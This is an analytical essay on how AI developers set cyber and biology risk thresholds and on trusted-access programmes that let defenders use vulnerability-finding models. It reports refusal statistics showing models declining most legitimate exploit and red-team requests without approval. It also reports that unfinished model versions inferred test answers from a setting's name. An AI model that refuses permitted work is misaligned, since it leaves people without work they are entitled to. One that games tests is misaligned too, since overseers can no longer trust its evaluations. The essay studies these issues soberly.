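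*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that whether harm is instantaneous or irremediable "is not the relevant question". The passage concerns persuasive AI, which might prevent people from correcting the problem by convincing them that it poses no danger. A cyberattacker can similarly prevent repair by destroying the backups or taking over the systems that staff need for recovery. The possibility of repair is a good reason to worry less about ordinary data theft, but not about attacks on hospitals and power supplies, which are the most likely to cause severe harm.

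### Patches and legitimate work

Once someone finds a flaw in a program, its maker can send a repair to every user. A vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute, and it may not work against the next pathogen. In 2025, Anthropic made the broader argument that stricter safeguards for cyber might prove unnecessary because defenders could use the same abilities, while it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities" for biological and similar weapons.

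A patch protects only the machines that install it. A hospital may run a scanner for 15 years on software that its manufacturer no longer updates, and a power company may not be able to restart a control system to apply a patch. So patching protects least in the places where an attack would do the most physical harm.

The most practical reason is the overlap with legitimate security work. Security staff find flaws and write exploits every day to learn which repairs are urgent, so a model that refuses all such requests is of little use to them. Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless cyber work, but it lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities.

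Biology has the same problem on a smaller scale. A student working out why an experiment with a respiratory virus failed may need the same advice as someone with bad intentions, and OpenAI restricts such help for ordinary users. Both fields now have trusted access programmes. Individuals can apply to the cyber programme, but the biology programme is for vetted organisations. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards let through 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

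Developers therefore do accept safeguards that hinder legitimate users in biology. They may have been slower to do so in cyber because many more customers would have noticed. The larger number of affected customers could justify narrower safeguards or better vetting, but whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is supposed to depend only on its capability.

### Measurement and existing attackers

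A computer can check in seconds whether an exploit runs the attacker's code. Biology tests rely on substitute tasks, because nobody can responsibly test a model by having it make a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic plans to drop one of its biology tests, on evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders, because a high score may not mean that the resulting design would work.

Waiting for a test result before adding safeguards does less harm when the test is quick. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being over the threshold and, if it is, would do $1 billion of harm a year without safeguards. Waiting two weeks for a decisive test then allows about $4 million in expected harm, while waiting a year allows $100 million. On these figures, precaution is worth much more in biology, where a decisive test may take a year or never happen.

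This argument works only if the quick test is accurate, and Irregular's quick test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max missed most of that model's progress. A company also needs time to build safeguards after it gets the test result, as OpenAI learned with Astra.

Developers have better measurements of how much models help people in biology than in cyber. OpenAI cites earlier studies of how much models helped people with real laboratory work, and Anthropic runs trials with experts and non-experts. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model. Scores on exploits are more precise than such ratings, but they don't measure how much a model helps a person.

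The last premise is that many people can already break into computers, whereas very few can make a biological weapon. If thousands of criminals already know how to hack, a model that teaches one more changes little. This reasoning fits OpenAI's "net new" requirement.

But existing attackers are also the people most ready to use a new tool. If 5,000 criminal groups each get 10% more done with a model, victims face as much extra activity as 500 new groups would produce, even though nobody has learned a new skill. Anyone misusing a model for biology must still obtain materials and do the physical work, while a hacker can use an exploit as soon as the model has written it. The premise supports less concern about teaching beginners known techniques, but not about automation or new exploits, both of which OpenAI's definition of High covers.

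Together, the premises reasonably support Anthropic's decision to set a biology threshold first, but they are weaker support for having no cyber threshold at all. By June 2026 Anthropic's safeguards no longer followed its policy's division between the two fields, since it blocked high-risk work in both biology and cybersecurity for users of Fable 5.

### Astra reverses the order

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and compared its response with its June 2025 preparations for High biology capability. In September, cyber overtook biology on OpenAI's scale when the company rated Astra Critical in cyber while continuing to treat it as High in biology.

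The High rating in biology was still a precaution. Astra passed three of the four tests for that level, one of them only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. It failed the fourth, on published laboratory protocols, scoring 41% against a threshold of 54%. OpenAI says further studies of real laboratory work may change its conclusion. OpenAI moved from doubt to a finding on Critical cyber capability in less than a month, but 14 months after ChatGPT agent it still had no finding on High biology capability.

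For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of how well a model predicts biological results, three of them new. Astra did not reach the indicative threshold on any of them. Where OpenAI tested more than one version, the table gives Astra's better score.

| Prediction task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
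| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well coronaviruses enter cells with different mammals' receptors | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves (lower is better) | Not reported | 12.58 | 9.40 |

### Capability, measurement or thresholds

The comparison between Astra and Sol is the best evidence that the reversal reflects real capability, because it doesn't depend on where OpenAI set its thresholds. Astra made one clear gain over Sol on the biology tests and otherwise scored about the same, but it was far ahead on both cyber tests, FrontierCyber and Sandbox Bench.

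SecureBio's results were also mixed. Astra did slightly worse than Sol on two sets of biology questions but set records on two others. It was better at reproducing published AI models for biology, reaching 83% of their original performance compared with Sol's 69%. That task is largely programming, so the improvement may come more from Astra's coding ability than from a better understanding of biology.

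The quick, reliable checks that make cyber capability easier to measure probably also make it easier for models to practise, which may help explain the difference in capability between cyber and biology. METR found that Mythos 5.1, like other frontier models, was especially strong at tasks with clear measures of success and plenty of objective feedback. A model working on an exploit can run it and try again hundreds of times in a day, while a biologist may wait days for one result.

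Anthropic's biology experts found weaknesses where such feedback is missing. Those who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 no better than Mythos 5. Testers also complained that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas and made errors of scale that only knowledgeable users were likely to catch.

Poor measurement could still hide some biological ability. OpenAI calls its thresholds for the three new tests preliminary and says they were difficult to set, though it surveyed 14 outside experts. In one of the tests it is retiring, the model had to find the one working design among five candidates for each protein target. Random guessing would score 20%, but Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0%. Scores that far below chance suggest something other than knowledge of proteins affected the answers. OpenAI also found that some unfinished versions of the model had worked out from the name of a setting that only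 one candidate was correct.

The four tests for Critical also cover only part of OpenAI's definition. They all concern novel design, one of five bottlenecks that OpenAI's experts identified. The others are coming up with ideas, laboratory help, operational help and laboratory automation. A model that fails at novel design probably can't help an expert create a new kind of threat. But OpenAI would also rate a model as Critical if, connected to the right equipment, it could produce a known, regulated threat without human intervention. The four tests can't rule this out because it doesn't require a new design. Astra's weak score on laboratory protocols is some evidence that it lacks this ability.

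The two Critical thresholds aren't equally demanding. OpenAI says the level is for a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". A novel pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones fits that description. Skilled human teams already find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened browsers. Astra is new because it can do this without a person guiding the research. A Critical cyber model may therefore depart less from existing threats than a Critical biology model would. The ratings don't show that Astra is more likely to cause a catastrophe through hacking than through biology.

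A real difference in capability is probably the largest part of the explanation, because Astra was far more capable than Sol in one field and barely differed from it in the other. Measurement explains why OpenAI could be so definite about cyber. The two fields also have different thresholds, so a rating of Critical in one and High in the other doesn't show which is more dangerous.

### The worst cases OpenAI prepares for

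OpenAI published its three cyber scenarios for Astra (a self-spreading exploit, disrupted infrastructure and a financial break-in). It studied three biology scenarios at the High level, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker, but withheld the details because they could help someone plan an attack. It is preparing four more biology scenarios for the Critical level and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to help define the threats. Outsiders can discuss whether OpenAI chose the right cyber scenarios, but they have to trust OpenAI and the few third parties that saw the material about the biology ones.

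The cyber scenarios aren't all as severe as OpenAI's framework suggests. The financial one involves "multibillion-dollar consequences", while the framework's standard for economic harm is hundreds of billions, so a $5 billion theft would fall far short. The infrastructure scenario has no figure, and its death toll could range from none to thousands depending on what failed and for how long. Either OpenAI prepares for some cyber harms below its own definition of severe, which would be sensible, or it expects the damage to spread well beyond the first victim.

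The scenarios also differ in how much help an attacker needs. OpenAI worries less about a single biology answer getting past one layer of its safeguards because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored advice, which gives its monitors many chances to notice. A single success can matter more in cyber, since anyone can copy a working exploit and reuse it without returning to the model. If the exploit spreads by itself, the attacker may not need to do anything further. In this respect the case for caution is stronger in cyber, even if the worst biological attack would kill far more people.

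## The argument that capable models help defenders more

In 2025, Anthropic suggested that cyber capabilities might not need stricter safeguards because defenders could use them too. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built access programmes around a fuller version of that argument. A software company has source code and test systems that outsiders often lack, and it can run a strong model on its own code before attackers have anything comparable. When it fixes a flaw, the fix protects every customer who installs it. Other developers will soon build equally capable models, so withholding one from defenders only leaves the flaws in place for someone else to find. Giving defenders the capability first therefore lowers the total risk.

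The argument depends most on the claim that other developers are close to building such a model. If nobody else were, locking it away would probably be safer than sharing it with anyone. In *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Anthropic expects these capabilities to be widely accessible "within months".

### How developers came to rely on it

In late 2025 the argument mostly described a goal. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI said it mainly aimed to strengthen security teams, which are outnumbered and short of resources. OpenAI was also running a private beta of Aardvark, an agent that scans code for vulnerabilities and proposes patches.

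By August 2026 OpenAI was using the argument to justify releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment, but it considered defenders' access crucial.

Anthropic drew a more restrictive conclusion from similar reasoning. Its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), stated that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of models like Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic hoped that limited access would give the most important defenders an "asymmetric advantage".

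The argument supports giving defenders a head start. It supports general release much less, because attackers get the model too. A developer that releases a model widely therefore still has to rely on safeguards.

### The programmes

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with roughly 50 partners, which used Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also scans open-source software and reports flaws to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers.

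Two other programmes reach more users. The Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals use Claude without some of its cyber safeguards. Claude Security scans a company's code and proposes fixes. It began using Mythos 5 in August. Customers receive the model's findings but can't use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This makes it harder to use the model for other purposes, though a list of flaws in someone else's code would still be useful to an attacker.

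OpenAI's programme, called Trusted Access for Cyber or Daybreak access, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to incidents, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research. The table lists the rules as they stood on OpenAI's help page at the end of November.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
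|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals only if the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

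Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use, and has required individual members to use hardware security keys since September. A stolen Daybreak account would be far more valuable to a criminal than an ordinary one.

### What approval changes

OpenAI found that with Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, up from 2.4%, and 76.9% of red-teaming requests (simulated attacks on systems the user is allowed to test), up from 7.4%. Astra also completed every request to find, analyse or patch vulnerabilities.

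Even with Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains and bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, completed 95% in that evaluation when OpenAI introduced it in August. OpenAI can therefore unlock one kind of help without unlocking every kind.

Based on these figures, the argument depends heavily on whether defenders have approval. Defenders need proofs of concept to confirm flaws and decide which to fix first, but Astra almost never provides one without approval. Under the November rules, Daybreak Blue alone doesn't give defenders Astra's higher completion rate either, so fewer of them can get that rate than the name suggests.

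### How many flaws developers have fixed

Anthropic publishes running totals for its open-source work. The November figures come from its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and Openwall (2026) quoted the May figures for reports and patches.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

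The patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog grew. Over those 164 days, Anthropic's reported total rose by about 21 a day and the patched total by about 3. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years. This estimate is rough because some of the reports are wrong, maintainers may fix the worst flaws first, and Anthropic removed duplicates from its November totals.

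VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reports a much lower figure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), with 217 fixes, only 15 of them added since early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer has not replied to Anthropic. The larger number better measures how many flaws maintainers have fixed.

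VulnCheck also misreads the rise in duplicates, from 2 to about 1,670 in two months, as confirmation that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "duplicate" in the ledger means a match with another of Anthropic's own findings. Better evidence that other people find the same flaws came in June, when VulnCheck noted several patches that predated Anthropic's reports, and an OpenSSL flaw that the startup AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. If defenders independently find the same flaws, attackers with similar models probably can too, which makes it more important to fix each flaw quickly.

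Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck concludes that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if patches had arrived in time, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only the 75 flaws that maintainers had patched by then, out of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported, so it did not yet include the slow cases.

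Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Customers used Claude Security with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the fact that a company can change its own code immediately, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Defenders therefore have an advantage when they control the code, but it is much weaker for open-source software that thousands of companies use and few help maintain.

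### The burden on maintainers

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. AI-generated reports were already burdening volunteers before Glasswing began (Axios, *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, March 2026).

Anthropic pays outside security firms to check many of its findings, and the firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 they reviewed. Five-sixths of the candidate findings remain unreviewed. The confirmed findings include real flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude's severity ratings are less reliable. In one analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

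Human review became the bottleneck, so in October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them and leaves maintainers to check them. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen adds that since 26 October curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Attackers can read those issues before a fix exists.

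Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and says the service is meant for those that can keep up. Anthropic has also supported a programme that helps maintainers process reports, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, which The Next Web describes as credits. Credits pay for more AI work, which helps if models write good patches but much less if there are too few people to review them.

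More offensive skill doesn't necessarily make a model better at finding and reporting flaws. In one OpenAI test of both tasks, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports.

### From a patch to a protected machine

Anthropic notes on its dashboard that a released patch may not be widely installed, and the dashboard's counts stop at the release. The May update says that users often take a long time to install patches, but gives no figure. In 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals and many other organisations 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used.

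Publishing a patch can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. On ExploitBench, where the model always receives the patch, Astra scored 39.0% even on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. A model given a patch can therefore often produce a working exploit, though the score doesn't measure how much the patch helped.

Slow installation of patches is more dangerous when attackers can write exploits faster. For example, if half of the remaining unpatched machines installed a fix every 30 days, an attacker who needed 60 days to write an exploit would find 25% of machines still vulnerable, while one who needed a single day would find 98%. Glasswing increases the number of patches, and each one gives attackers another chance to write an exploit before every machine is patched. Leaving a flaw unpatched would still be worse if attackers were going to find it anyway.

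In reply, Anthropic recommends that software makers release fixes faster and make updates easier, and that network defenders install updates sooner. It also recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch, such as multi-factor authentication and detailed logs. Anthropic acknowledges that none of this advice is new. Many organisations have failed to follow it for years, and access to a better model doesn't give them staff to test updates or permission to restart a factory's control system.

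### Defenders outside the programmes

In August, Axios reported that frontier models were refusing a large share of defenders' requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, the model passed requests to find vulnerabilities to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*. Anthropic has since loosened this restriction, and Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities.

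A small hospital writes little software and couldn't fix most of the flaws a model found in its equipment. It benefits if its suppliers use these programmes and it then installs their updates. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reports that Anthropic recruited 11 firms in October to bring Claude to defenders of industrial systems. This may help some organisations that can't do the work themselves.

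Fixing code also doesn't stop attackers who log in with stolen passwords or deceive an employee, though models can help defend against them in other ways. At one Glasswing partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account. But neither company has published figures for this kind of defence comparable to its vulnerability counts.

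### How long the head start lasts

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. Attackers can train these models to stop refusing harmful requests, then run them without monitoring. Open-weight models also help defenders who can't get into an access programme, but they end defenders' exclusive access, which the argument relies on.

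If that gap held for Astra, released in September 2026, an equally capable open model would appear around March or April 2027. This date is a rough estimate because the gap is an average, and a theft or a less careful competitor could shorten the head start.

A six-month head start is enough for some software, and easily enough for a browser that updates itself. Under the usual disclosure rules, a flaw becomes public 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes first. If a maintainer released a patch just before the 90-day limit, the flaw would become public around day 135, leaving roughly two months of the head start to update any remaining installations. But this schedule depends on someone reporting the flaw on the day the model finds it, and by November Anthropic had reported only 13% of its candidates.

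### A lasting advantage and a dangerous transition

In its May update, Anthropic warns of an "interim period" in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, and predicts that much safer code and much less hacking will follow. It doesn't claim that defenders are already safer. Both predictions can be true because fixing flaws reduces the risk of an attack only a little until most of them are fixed. If a product has 100 exploitable flaws and an attacker's model has an independent 5% chance of finding each one, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Fixing 50 of the flaws lowers this to 92%, fixing 90 lowers it to 40%, and fixing 99 lowers it to 5%.

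The case for a lasting advantage is strongest for new software. If a company scans its code before release, it can remove a flaw without disclosing it, publishing a patch or waiting for customers to install one. When CyberScoop covered an earlier Anthropic scanning tool, it quoted the company's expectation that AI would soon scan "a significant share of the world's code". Online services benefit similarly because the operator can update them for everyone. Old equipment that no longer receives updates gains nothing from better scanning, and it is worse off as exploits become easier to develop, until someone replaces or isolates it.

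The transition may also repeat. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. In November, GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 high-severity flaws in the browser. The counts aren't comparable enough to show whether Firefox is running out of flaws, but stronger models kept finding flaws in a program that earlier models had already searched. As long as this continues, defenders will have more urgent repairs to make with each new generation of models, and attackers will be able to find the same flaws once they obtain a comparable model.

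Defenders gain from such a cycle only if they can find vulnerabilities, fix them and install the fixes faster than the capability spreads. Large software companies that update their products automatically can probably do this with a six-month lead. Volunteer projects with a growing backlog, and the hospitals and factories that depend on them, probably can't yet.
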